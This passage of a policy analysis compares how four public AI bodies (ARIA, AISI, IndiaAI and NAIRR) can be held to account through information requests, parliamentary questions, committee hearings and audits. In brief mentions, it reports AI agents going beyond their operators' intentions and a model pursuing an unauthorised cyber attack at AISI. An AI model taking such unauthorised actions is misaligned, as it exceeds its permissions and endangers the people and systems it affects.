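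The third test gives the strongest case for distance. Companies, foreign governments and Parliament use the facts AISI publishes, and those facts lose value if readers think a minister could edit them. Narayan's statement shows the difficulty, because Parliament heard about an AISI incident from a minister who helps to answer for AISI. The statement covered incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, and AISI was among the organisations that had reported one. The UK handles a similar problem in official statistics by giving the job to an authority that answers to Parliament and not to ministers.

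AISI therefore meets at least one test, and probably two, which makes it eligible for distance but does not entitle it to any. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies* allows new bodies only as a "last resort", and requires approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before any announcement. In June 2026 the government told Parliament that it had no plans to update the guidance (UK Parliament, 2026). AISI's success as a directorate is evidence that an alternative exists, so a strict official could accept every argument above and still refuse approval. New bodies remain possible, however, as the government announced ten between July 2024 and February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026).

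A fund that allocates computing time gets a different result. It needs technical reviewers, but a ministry could hire a panel of them. It establishes few facts that ministers would want to distort. The strongest reason to keep it at a distance is impartiality, since a minister who picks which start-ups get scarce processors will be suspected of favouring friends or marginal seats. This supports keeping ministers out of individual awards while letting them set the budget and eligibility rules.

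None of the tests covers tolerance of failure, so a fund for risky research such as ARIA would have to qualify as a technical function, which is not really why anyone wanted it at arm's length. The Institute for Government calls the tests narrow and wants to replace them. Its first proposed replacement is whether a public body would be more effective than another structure, according to Public Sector Executive's *Report proposes new tests for creation of public bodies*.

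### Should AISI stay inside government?

The case for keeping AISI where it is rests on its access and its record. Its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the head of government in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). An outside body could do the same, but it would probably wait longer for a reply and see less of the government's secret intelligence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and count ten other countries that have set up similar organisations. The democratic argument, which comes from the government's general policy, is that elected ministers should answer for important decisions.

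Ministers have also argued for independence. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that planned legislation would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, so that it could act fully in the interests of British citizens. Two years later it is still a directorate. The witness to the Commons committee gave reasons that apply here, including that it is hard for a department to show that its work is independent and to take a long view. The Institute for Government adds that the "last resort" rule has led to bad decisions, such as the abolition of the Audit Commission, which used to audit English councils.

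The two sides are partly arguing about different work, since access helps most with confidential advice and independence helps most with published findings. Independence would not by itself make companies hand over their models, which is why some proposals would also give AISI legal powers. Independence would also make AISI slower to create or change, while the technology it tests changes every few months.

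Several arrangements fall between a directorate and a statutory corporation. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* says a body's type should depend on how much freedom it needs from ministers. The type closest to a department is an executive agency, which stays legally part of the department but has its own chief executive and published targets. The chief executive would normally be an accounting officer, so Parliament would have a named person to question about AISI's money. A smaller step would be a published rule that AISI's directors, not ministers, decide when to publish test results and what to say in them, with a stated exception for national security. Ministers could withdraw the rule, but they would have to do so publicly.

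## Getting information out of each body

A body's distance from ministers is a poor guide to how much the public can make it disclose. The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers AISI, which is part of a government department, but not ARIA, which Parliament placed much further from ministers. To compare what the law in each country requires, suppose a citizen asks all four bodies for a list of everyone who received money or computing time in the past year, the terms on which they received it, and any safety tests the body required or carried out.

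A freedom of information law gives access to existing records, and officials don't have to write a new one to answer a question. Someone who asks why a programme failed to test a model may therefore get nothing. It is better to ask for any document that requires or reports a safety test, and for confirmation if the body holds none, since that confirmation can be useful too. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that the consultancy Valliance asked the UK's technology department, DSIT, about trials under its agreement with OpenAI, and learned that there had been none in the seven months since the signing.

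| | ARIA | AISI | IndiaAI | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Environmental Information Regulations 2004 only | Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Right to Information Act 2005 | US Freedom of Information Act for the federal agency; California Public Records Act for the university |
| Who may ask | Anyone | Anyone | Indian citizens | Anyone |
| Where to write | ARIA | Cabinet Office | Digital India Corporation | NSF; University of California San Diego |
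| Normal deadline | 20 working days | 20 working days | 30 days | 20 working days; 10 days for the university to say whether it will disclose |
| Appeal | ARIA's own review, the Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | Cabinet Office's own review, the Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | A senior officer in the same body, then the Central Information Commission | NSF, then a federal court; for the university, a state court |

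### ARIA

The Freedom of Information Act applies mainly to the bodies listed in its Schedule 1, and ARIA is outside the Act because nobody added it to that list. Several other statutes use the Act's definition of "public authority", and Schedule 3 of UK Parliament's ARIA Act inserts ARIA into them as a separate item beside that definition. The drafters would not have needed to do this if ARIA already fell within it. Critics often describe the omission as an express exclusion. *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022), from mySociety, a charity that campaigns for open government, calls ARIA "explicitly excluded".

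ARIA's omission from the Freedom of Information Act was deliberate. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, moved an amendment to make ARIA a public authority under the Act and change Schedule 1 to match. The House of Lords rejected the amendment by 134 votes to 126 on 14 December 2021, according to UK Parliament's record of the vote. A former government information lawyer points out in Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) that adding a new public body to the schedule is routine.

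Section 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets ministers add a body to Schedule 1 by order if a statute created it and ministers appoint at least some of its members. ARIA appears to meet both conditions, so a government that decided to add it would probably not need a new Act.

#### The argument over the exemption

The government's main reason for keeping ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act was its small size. Its policy statement of March 2021 described a body with "minimal administrative capacity" and promised to remove the burden of handling requests. Lord Callanan, the minister who took the bill through the Lords, called the Act a "truly malign piece of legislation". Four years later Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former ARIA board member, told peers that he had no plans to bring ARIA under the Act. He said ARIA had spent 300 hours in a few months on environmental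 requests alone, and that other countries had failed to copy ARIA's model, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), because they controlled their versions too tightly (Hansard, 2025).

Three hundred hours is about eight weeks of work for one person, a real but manageable burden for ARIA, which had 53 staff in March 2025. DARPA has always been subject to the US Freedom of Information Act. News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption* quotes Maurice Frankel of the Campaign for Freedom of Information, who said DARPA receives about 47 requests a year. He added that parish councils and GP surgeries cope with the British Act on far smaller budgets. Vallance replied that DARPA is much larger than ARIA, which is true, but 47 requests a year would not need a large staff. His own party, Labour, had taken the other side in opposition, when its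 front bench supported the Clement-Jones amendment.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's information laws, also warned peers that leaving ARIA out of the Act would cause a lack of transparency and trust. It argued that the Act already had safeguards for legitimate secrets. These include exemptions for commercial interests and for research that a body intends to publish.

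#### The 2022 decision

Ministers had described their position on ARIA as "evidence-informed", so in May 2021 a requester asked the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which was setting ARIA up, for the evidence. BEIS refused under section 35(1)(a) of the Act, which exempts information about the making of government policy. The dispute ended in decision IC-144871-H3T3, published as the ICO's *Decision notice* (2022).

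The ICO agreed that the exemption applied. Section 35 covers a whole class of information, so a department doesn't have to show that release would do harm, only that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. BEIS failed to show this. It had argued that officials needed a safe space to debate a live policy, and that without one future advice would be less frank. The ICO gave some weight to the safe space, but noted that the government had already announced its decision in March 2021. It did not think ministers and advisers were so easily deterred from speaking frankly. It also saw a contradiction in invoking DARPA's success while dropping the openness that DARPA had always worked under. The ICO gave BEIS 35 days to hand over the material.

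The ICO ruled for the requester on 29 April 2022, nine weeks after the ARIA Bill became law and too late for the peers and MPs who had voted on the exemption to use the evidence. On the same day the ICO (2022) let BEIS withhold other papers about ARIA, and in November the ICO (2022) let it withhold ministers' emails and instant messages on the subject. The disclosure still embarrassed the government, with experts saying in openDemocracy's *Revealed* that it confirmed "how weak the government's case is".

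#### Environmental requests

The Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which came from EU law, also cover bodies that carry out public administration but are not on the Freedom of Information Act's list. The journalist Lucas Amin used them in August 2024 to ask who had received money from ARIA's "Scoping Our Planet" project, how much, and what research they had promised. ARIA accepted that the regulations applied to it but denied that details of a project on measuring the climate were environmental information. It kept to that position after its chief executive reviewed the refusal.

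The ICO disagreed, and its reasoning could help other requesters. Under the regulations, environmental information includes plans and programmes "likely to affect" the environment, and the likelihood must be real and significant but can be below 50%. ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) explains that ARIA's grants could lead to better climate monitoring, and then to changes in behaviour that would reduce harm to the climate, which was a close enough link to qualify. ARIA then released the promised outputs of 11 organisations, which shared over £5 million, and published the sums. The ICO allowed it to withhold some technical details from two university projects to protect their commercial interests. Amin had waited 28 weeks for the research outputs, against a legal limit of 20 working days. According to his lawyers, Mishcon de Reya (2025), the decision was the first to establish that ARIA is subject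 to the regulations.

It is uncertain whether the same route would open up ARIA's AI work. The regulations list energy among the factors that can affect the environment, so a requester could argue that they cover the programme on cheaper AI hardware because it will change how much electricity data centres use. It would be harder to argue this for Safeguarded AI, ARIA's programme of research on making AI systems safe. Still, ARIA now seems to handle such requests more promptly. ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025) reproduces its answer to a member of the public who asked in October 2025 about its legal duty to protect biodiversity. ARIA replied exactly 20 working days later, explaining that it owned no land and had no biodiversity plan, and attached its annual report.

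#### What ARIA publishes, and other places to ask

The best source for the first part of the citizen's request is what ARIA publishes voluntarily. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), which it updates every three months, covers upcoming contracts, signed contracts and grants, and invoices, all above £25,000. In early 2026 it listed a £186,017 Safeguarded AI grant to Timaeus Research and two contracts for the AI hardware programme, worth about £2.0 million and £3.5 million, which ARIA awarded without competition.

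The lists have gaps. ARIA removes individuals' names. The invoices show that an organisation called CommonAI received £6.3 million in January 2026, but give the purpose only as "Research Project". The document has no contract terms and does not mention safety tests, so it does not answer the rest of the citizen's request.

Someone who wants the terms of ARIA's agreements can ask the other parties. Most UK universities are public authorities under the Freedom of Information Act or its Scottish equivalent, and they received more than a third of ARIA's research funding in 2025–26. A university would probably consult ARIA before releasing a grant agreement and might redact parts of it, but the Act would still apply. ARIA's sponsor department is also covered, so the public can request anything ARIA sends it. For example, when Matt Clifford stayed on briefly as ARIA's chair while moving to Anthropic,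 McDonald required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight on how it was handling the conflict of interest. A citizen could request those reports from the department but not from ARIA.

### AISI

The Freedom of Information Act covers whole departments, so requests about AISI go to the Cabinet Office and should name the institute. Papers from before July 2026 may be harder to find, because DSIT's work is now split between three departments. The Act requires officials to give requesters reasonable help, which should include saying who else might hold a document.

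Narrow requests, such as for the results for one named model, work better because a central government department can refuse a request if finding the material would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. DSIT also refused a request for four ministers' exchanges with chatbots as too burdensome (DSIT, 2025). Even a reasonable request can be delayed. The ICO (2026) found that DSIT had missed the 20-day deadline on one request and ordered it to reply within 30 days.

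#### The likely exemptions

The Cabinet Office would probably cite national security to withhold test results, since AISI measures how well models can help with cyber attacks and biological weapons. Section 24 lets a department withhold information if this is necessary to protect national security and the public interest favours withholding it. Information that came from an intelligence agency, or relates to one, has stronger protection under section 23, usually with no public interest test. Complaining can still be worthwhile. In a case about the 2024 general election, the ICO (2025) did not uphold the complaint against DSIT's use of section 24, but during the investigation DSIT released some of what it had withheld.

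Section 41 protects confidential information that a department obtained from someone else, if that person could sue over its release. It fits the technical details an AI company hands over with an unreleased model. The ICO (2026) let the Home Office use it, along with the policy exemption, to withhold an evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum claims.

The exemption for information obtained in confidence applies less clearly to test scores that AISI produces itself, because AISI did not obtain them from the company, though they might reveal information that it did obtain. It applies even less clearly to signed access agreements. In a 2006 case about an airport's deal with Ryanair, a tribunal held that a concluded contract is not information "obtained" from the other side, since both parties made it. The Cabinet Office might therefore have to rely on section 43 to withhold an access agreement.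 That section protects commercial interests but requires a public interest test. The companies would probably object to disclosure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

#### What AISI publishes

AISI publishes a lot about its tests, but seldom in a form that answers a question about one company. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from more than 30 systems, and AISI says the report is not meant to compare specific models or developers. AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous test tasks to prevent misuse. It reports that it found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reports that two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to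 break through their safeguards for certain harmful requests. AISI names neither model, so a business choosing between them could not use the finding.

AISI can be more specific when it chooses. In October 2026 it published an investigation of an incident at the institute in which Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, pursued a cyber attack that nobody had authorised.

The UK government has also published some of its terms with companies. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's models. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding, but it is "without prejudice to any binding agreements". That wording allows for separate contracts, which the citizen should ask for by name if any exist.

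Procurement notices identify some of the organisations that AISI pays, but they can be hard to find because AISI cannot sign contracts itself. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice on the government's procurement website, Find Tender, lists the buyer as a commercial team that DSIT shared with the energy department. A search for AISI as the buyer would miss this notice, so it is better to search the titles.

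### IndiaAI

India's Right to Information Act 2005 applies to any "public authority", which section 2(h) defines as a body that the Constitution, a law or a government order set up. The definition also covers bodies that the government owns, controls or substantially finances. For IndiaAI, the relevant body is Digital India Corporation, which almost certainly qualifies because the ministry created it to run government programmes and largely pays for them.

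The start-ups that IndiaAI supports are probably outside the Right to Information Act. In a 2013 case about cooperative banks in Kerala, the Supreme Court held that subsidies and grants do not normally make a private body a public authority, unless the body could hardly survive without them. A citizen who wants a start-up's test results would therefore probably have to request them from IndiaAI, which may not have a copy.

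Confusion over whether IndiaAI belongs to the corporation or the ministry matters less here than it would in a lawsuit. Under section 6(3), an officer who receives a request for information that another public authority holds must transfer the request to that authority within five days. Applicants must be Indian citizens, so a foreign researcher would need an Indian colleague to apply.

#### Duties to publish without a request

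Section 4(1)(b) of the Act also requires public authorities to publish, before anyone asks, how they run their subsidy programmes, among other things. This includes the amounts allocated and details of the beneficiaries. IndiaAI sells computing time below cost, which is a subsidy in the ordinary sense. It should therefore already publish a full list of recipients and amounts, and a citizen can ask where to find it. Press announcements are no substitute, because they tend to cover the biggest recipients, such as Sarvam AI, which the government chose in April 2025 to build a large Indian model.

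#### Exemptions and recent changes

Officials asked for contract terms or safety tests are most likely to cite section 8(1)(d), which protects trade secrets and commercial confidence unless a larger public interest justifies disclosure. Section 8(1)(a) protects the state's security and its strategic, scientific or economic interests, which an official could stretch to cover much of AI policy.

A 2015 decision by India's Supreme Court helps people who request information. The Reserve Bank of India had refused to release its inspection reports on commercial banks, arguing that it held them in trust for the banks. The court ordered disclosure because the regulator's duty was to the public. Safety tests on a private company's model are similar, since a public body examines a firm that would prefer to keep the findings private. The precedent may not last, however, because banks have gone back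 to the court to contest it.

Parliament has weakened the right to information about named people. Section 8(1)(j) used to let officials withhold personal information only if it had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if its release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. They also had to weigh the larger public interest. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 replaced this with a plain exemption for personal information, which took effect in November 2025. Section 8(2) still lets an official release exempt material when the public interest outweighs the harm. The change should have little effect on requests for a list of companies, but it could make it much harder to find out which students received computing time or who sat on the panel that chose the start-ups.

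The government can also exempt "intelligence and security organisations" from almost all of the Act by adding them to a schedule under Section 24. In November 2023 it added CERT-In, the ministry's cyber-security response team. IndiaAI's computing programme would not fit that description. India's AI Safety Institute might come closer if its work moved towards national security.

An applicant who gets a refusal, or no answer, can appeal to a senior officer in the same body and then to the Central Information Commission. The commission can fine the responsible official personally, up to 25,000 rupees (about 300 US dollars), for an unjustified refusal or delay, which the UK's Commissioner cannot do. But the commission has long had a heavy backlog, and an order that arrives after a year or more is of limited use if companies have already replaced the model in question.

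### NAIRR

The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so it applies to NSF but not to the University of California. NSF holds the signed agreement, the university's proposal and the university's reports to the agency, so requests for these should go to NSF. It is harder to say how access works for records that stay at the university.

#### Forsham v. Harris

The Supreme Court answered that question in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). Doctors and scientists at private institutions had used about $15 million of federal grants to study treatments for diabetes, and had found signs that some common drugs raised the risk of death from heart disease. Other doctors doubted the finding and asked the government for the raw data. The agency that paid for the study had a right to inspect the data and to take permanent possession of them, but had never done either. The court held by seven votes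 to two that the data were not "agency records". The Act covers records that an agency has created or obtained, and a right to obtain them isn't enough.

For NAIRR, this means that a report becomes open to a federal request once the centre sends it to NSF, but a spreadsheet kept in San Diego is not, even if NSF could demand it. Congress amended the Act in 2007 to include records that a government contractor keeps for an agency, but only under a records management contract. A cooperative agreement to run a research service does not qualify.

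#### The rule on research data

In 1998 Congress partly reversed the effect of *Forsham*. Critics of new air pollution rules had been unable to get the data from a Harvard study behind the rules, and Senator Richard Shelby secured a change in the law. Under the resulting regulation, if someone requests data from federally funded research, the agency must obtain them from the grantee and release them. This applies only if the findings have been published and the government has used them in an action with the force of law.

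This rule will seldom help with NAIRR. A list of who received computing time is an administrative record, not data that supports a published finding. Safety tests by a NAIRR-funded researcher could qualify if a federal agency later based a regulation on them, but the rule excludes trade secrets and commercial information.

#### California's records law

State law fills much of the gap. The University of California is a public body, so the California Public Records Act covers any record about public business that the university has prepared, owned, used or retained. That includes a spreadsheet in San Diego, whether or not NSF has seen it. The university can withhold trade secrets, as well as other records if it shows that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. A requester who disagrees can go straight to a state court, and the university must normally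 pay the requester's legal costs if the requester wins.

The centre's partner, the University of Texas at Austin, is subject to a different law. In Texas, a public body that wants to withhold a record usually must first ask the state's attorney general for a ruling, so the requester gets an outside opinion without suing.

State law has limits too. Reuters asked the university for information about the performance of venture capital funds in which the university had invested. The university did not hold the information, and in 2013 a California appeal court decided that it had no duty to get it from the funds. The same reasoning could protect records held by NAIRR's private partners, because a company that donates computing time may keep its own logs of how researchers used it. As long as the pilot's teams still keep the database of projects, NSF or the pilot's website is a better place to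 start than the university.

#### Exemptions in practice

For agreements with companies that supply NAIRR's computing, NSF would probably cite Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, it has generally been enough that the company keeps the information private in practice, and the company no longer has to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, and Exemption 6 protects personal privacy.

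A dispute over a different AI programme shows how much an agency can withhold. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records of the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release. The government agreed to a narrower request in September 2026 but then refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). These included the framework itself, which it withheld under exemptions for classified information, material covered by other secrecy laws, and internal deliberations. The lawsuit did produce an index that gives the framework's date and length. NAIRR is a civilian research programme, so NSF would have a much weaker claim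 to such secrecy.

NSF also publishes the amount, dates and a summary of each award in a public database, where the citizen can check the operations centre's funding without making a request.

Much of the public's access to NAIRR's records depends on who won the competition to operate it. If NSF had picked a private university, California's law would not have applied, and under *Forsham* the public would have had no right to the operator's own files. NSF can reduce that risk in future awards by requiring the operator to send it a regular list of recipients, amounts and any safety conditions, because anything NSF receives becomes a federal record.

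## Questioning the body in the legislature and auditing its money

A citizen who learns from a records request that a programme required no safety tests has no right to an explanation. A legislator can ask for one in public, and auditors who report to the legislature can check where the money went. The table shows who questions and who audits each of the four programmes.

| | ARIA | AISI | IndiaAI | NAIRR |
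|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers written questions | A minister at its sponsor department | A Cabinet Office minister | The electronics and IT minister | Nobody has to; NSF answers letters |
| Who appears at hearings | Its chair and chief executive | Its director, if ministers agree | Ministry officials | NSF's director; university staff by invitation or subpoena |
| Main committee | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | The same committee in practice | Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology | The science and appropriations committees of each chamber |
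| Who audits | Comptroller and Auditor General | Comptroller and Auditor General, as part of the Cabinet Office | An auditor whom India's Comptroller and Auditor General appoints | The university's own auditor, NSF's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office |

### Written questions

Any British MP or peer can send a minister a written question, and Parliament publishes the answer. They cannot send one to AISI or ARIA, so a minister answers for both. Ministers sometimes ask the head of an arm's-length body to write to the MP instead.

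Broad parliamentary questions tend to receive general answers. In February 2026 an MP asked what assessment DSIT had made of the way experts model the risks of frontier AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied 13 days later with a description of AISI's purpose and the people it works with, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April he answered another question, about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive abilities. He said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use and that AISI's role was to build up evidence, according to Parallel Parliament.

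An MP would probably learn more by asking for figures, such as how many models AISI tested before release in the past year and how many of those the developer released before the tests were finished. The minister could still refuse on security grounds, or because the answer would cost more than about £850 to prepare, but the refusal would be on the public record. The MP could then complain to the Commons Procedure Committee or ask a narrower question.

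In India, members of both houses can ask the Minister of Electronics and Information Technology about IndiaAI. The minister answers "starred" questions aloud, and members can follow up on the spot, while unstarred questions get only a written answer. These answers have become an important public source on IndiaAI, and the Press Information Bureau cites at least six of them in its background paper. The paper is mostly about outputs, such as the 38,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) IndiaAI had against a first target of 10,000, and the fellowships that over 200 students had received by July 2025, out of a planned 13,500.

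The citizen could not learn from any of those figures how much one start-up received or what tests it had to pass. An MP could ask for those details, but Indian parliamentary practice discourages questions about the daily running of state companies, so the Speaker might reject a question about a single agreement. If the minister promises to supply the information later, a Committee on Government Assurances tracks the promise.

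The US Congress has no equivalent system. Members write letters, and committees send follow-up questions after hearings. NSF usually has good reason to reply because Congress funds it, but a single member cannot force it to.

### Committee hearings

#### The UK rules for officials

A select committee is a group of MPs who examine a department or a subject. It can formally summon most people in the UK, but not members of either House, so it can only invite ministers. Under the government's guidance, known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants speak for their minister and under the minister's direction. If a committee asks for a named official, the minister should normally agree, but can send somebody else or come in person. Officials can explain a policy, but should not give their own opinion of it or reveal what they advised.

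Ministers used this discretion in 1986, when the Defence Committee wanted to question several named officials about a leaked letter in the Westland affair, a cabinet dispute over a helicopter company. The government refused and sent the head of the civil service instead. Parliament has never accepted the Osmotherly Rules, so a committee could insist on a witness, but this would bring it into conflict with the government as well as the official.

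The rules make an exception for accounting officers, who answer for public money in their own right. They make another for the officials in charge of the government's biggest projects, who are expected to account personally for how they have carried out that work. Ministers could extend this second exception to AISI's director without changing the law.

ARIA's leaders are not civil servants, and they speak for ARIA. If its chief executive refused an invitation, the committee could summon her as it would a company director, but the penalty for ignoring a summons is weak. Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before the Commons digital committee in 2018. The House admonished him in April 2019, and three months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

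#### The letter of 7 September 2026

The Business and Trade Committee had nearly finished an inquiry into AI and work when it tried to arrange a meeting with AISI in July 2026. On 8 July three ministers, including Narayan, appeared at what the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, called the final panel, according to the transcript of the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

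Almost two months later, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. AISI had then suggested a date in the party conference recess, when committee members would be away. Byrne called the meeting central to the evidence the committee needed and wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He wanted a date in a week when Parliament was sitting and a reply by 15 September.

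Byrne's letter gives only the committee's side, and there may be an innocent explanation for the delay. The government abolished AISI's department that July, and Parliament's summer recess fell in the same period. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that on 6 August Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, complained that ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go. For a few weeks, officials may not have known which minister could approve a meeting, but that doesn't explain why AISI eventually offered a date when MPs would be away.

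Byrne sent a copy to Narayan, by then the AI minister. This was sensible, because the Osmotherly Rules give the minister the final decision. The same day, Narayan published his written statement on the summer's AI incidents, including AISI's own, while the committee was still trying to arrange a meeting with the institute.

On 22 September the committee announced in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) that it had invited AISI and four AI companies to a public hearing. A day later Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne to welcome the hearing. De Zoete appeared without a summons on 13 October, about three months after the original request.

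The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses for the afternoon. The first consisted of AI researchers from outside government, including Geoffrey Irving, a former AISI chief scientist who no longer had to speak for a minister. The companies came second. De Zoete came last, with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, and Alexandra Jones, a director general at ARIA's sponsor department. Little is accountable for AISI's money, and Jones is the official who observes ARIA's board. Hearing the companies before AISI let MPs compare their accounts of the same testing.

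According to Byrne in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), officials admitted at the hearing that the government had not decided how or when it would act on AI safety. The inquiry it announced has no fixed end, so the committee can track promises and return to questions that witnesses did not answer. That could help with a body like AISI, whose work changes every few months. The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps in the UK's AI safety arrangements. By convention the government has two months to reply, so its answer is due in mid-January 2027. The committee can publish its view of that answer, but it cannot change AISI's budget or replace its director.

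#### Which committee follows AISI

Until July 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined DSIT, and therefore both AISI and ARIA. In September the Commons reorganised its committees to match the new departments. Byrne's committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Onwurah's became the Science and Technology Committee, whose official remit covers only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). On 15 September her committee still held a hearing on the break-up of DSIT, but all six witnesses listed for *Machinery of Government changes* came from outside government. Three cabinet ministers had sent a joint letter a week earlier.

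Since then Byrne's committee has followed AISI most closely, although AISI is outside its formal remit. The House appointed the committee to examine the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and its public bodies. This covers ARIA, but AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee examines. It is still reasonable for Byrne's committee to follow AISI, because Narayan is a minister in both departments and AI affects business.

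The arrangement depends on goodwill, though. If a future chair had less interest in AI, or the Cabinet Office objected, the work could lapse without anybody deciding to drop it. The administration committee could still formally ask about AISI's spending, but it also covers the whole civil service and the constitution. Someone who wants MPs to pursue a question about AISI should probably write to both committees.

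#### ARIA's session of 3 September 2025

ARIA had a much easier time with Parliament a year earlier. Matt Clifford, then its chair, and Ilan Gur, then its chief executive, appeared together before Onwurah's committee and took 73 questions. They had already answered a parliamentary science committee's follow-up questions in a letter that February (Clifford and Gur, 2025).

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), a transcript, shows what an MP can learn from a witness who made the decisions. Dr Allison Gardner asked about ethics, particularly in ARIA's research on cooling the climate. Gur described an oversight committee of outside experts. It can see all the information about the projects, reviews the proposals ARIA plans to fund and makes recommendations to him. Gardner asked whether the experts could tell ARIA to stop.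 "They don't," Gur replied, explaining that ARIA did not want committees making its decisions because they would favour the safest choices. The experts can, however, voice concerns publicly at any time without permission.

A records request could not have produced that exchange, even if the Freedom of Information Act covered ARIA, because Gur was explaining his reasons. MPs who thought that research on cooling the climate needed an outside veto now knew that there was none and that this was deliberate, so they could judge that choice.

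Gardner also asked how ARIA decides that a project has failed. Gur said that programme directors review their projects every quarter and grade them red, amber or green. Suraj Bramhavar, the first director to launch a programme, had decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and ARIA was closing them down. Gur raised the exemption from freedom of information himself and told the committee that it was "not a mandate to operate in secret".

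The session was also friendly. Onwurah praised ARIA's recruitment, and several early questions let the witnesses describe their successes. A civil servant in Gur's place would have had to present the arrangement as the minister's policy, and might have had to decline to say why officials had chosen it. Nobody at ARIA needed a minister's permission to attend, though the comparison with AISI is not entirely fair. ARIA's hearing was a routine review at a calm time, whereas Byrne wanted AISI to appear at short notice during a reorganisation.

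#### Committees in India and the United States

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which has members from both houses, is responsible for scrutinising IndiaAI. Each year it examines the ministry's budget request, questions ministry officials and reports to Parliament. The ministry normally has three months to say what it has done about the committee's recommendations, and the committee then publishes a second report on the response.

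The committee's hearings are private, so outsiders can read the published report but cannot watch officials being questioned. Ministers do not normally give evidence, and the government can withhold a document if it decides that disclosure would harm the safety or interests of the state. The rules also keep these committees out of day-to-day administration, so questions about IndiaAI's general policy on safety testing would fit the committee's role, but questions about the terms of one start-up's agreement might not.

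In the United States, NSF's director testifies before the committees that write the agency's budget and those that oversee science. Frank Würthwein, who runs the NAIRR operations centre, works for the University of California, so he would appear as an outside witness. A committee could invite or subpoena him.

Congress can punish a refusal more severely than Parliament does. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena. But prosecutors work for the executive branch, and they rarely charge an official whom the president has told to refuse. A university employee would have no such protection, so Congress may have more power over the operator of NAIRR than over the agency that supervises it.

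### Reports to the legislature

Hearings depend on a committee's interest, so some laws also require bodies to report regularly. ARIA must send a report and its accounts to Parliament each year. The 2025–26 report, which the House ordered to be printed on 15 July 2026, covers risk, ethics, pay and internal audit as well as research. Presenting a report does not automatically lead to a debate, and most such reports get little attention.

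ARIA pays the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars to carry out internal audits, and the firm produced four in 2025–26. An audit of the diversity of applicants gave ARIA's recruitment the second-highest of four ratings. The other three audits, including one of the controls for monitoring research programmes, gave the highest rating. The table of results contains nine recommended actions, but the text underneath accounts for only eight, three complete and five not yet due. This may be a slip, but a committee's staff could ask about it and clear it up with one email.

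The report also mentions that ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with AISI in July 2025. A committee that wants to know what came of the agreement now has two departments to ask.

No law requires AISI to report to Parliament. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses up to date on its work, but he set no timetable and the promise does not bind his successors. AISI's results also appear in its ministry's annual report. DSIT's 2025–26 report was Cavanaugh and Camilleri's source on the vulnerabilities AISI had found. The next such report will probably be the Cabinet Office's for 2026–27, in the summer of 2027. The minister could make a simple improvement by promising a separate annual report from AISI, with a date.

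The government should present Digital India Corporation's annual report, which covers IndiaAI, to both houses of India's Parliament, together with the auditor's report. The University of California reports to NSF on the NAIRR award, and NSF decides what to pass on to Congress.

### Votes on the money

#### The UK

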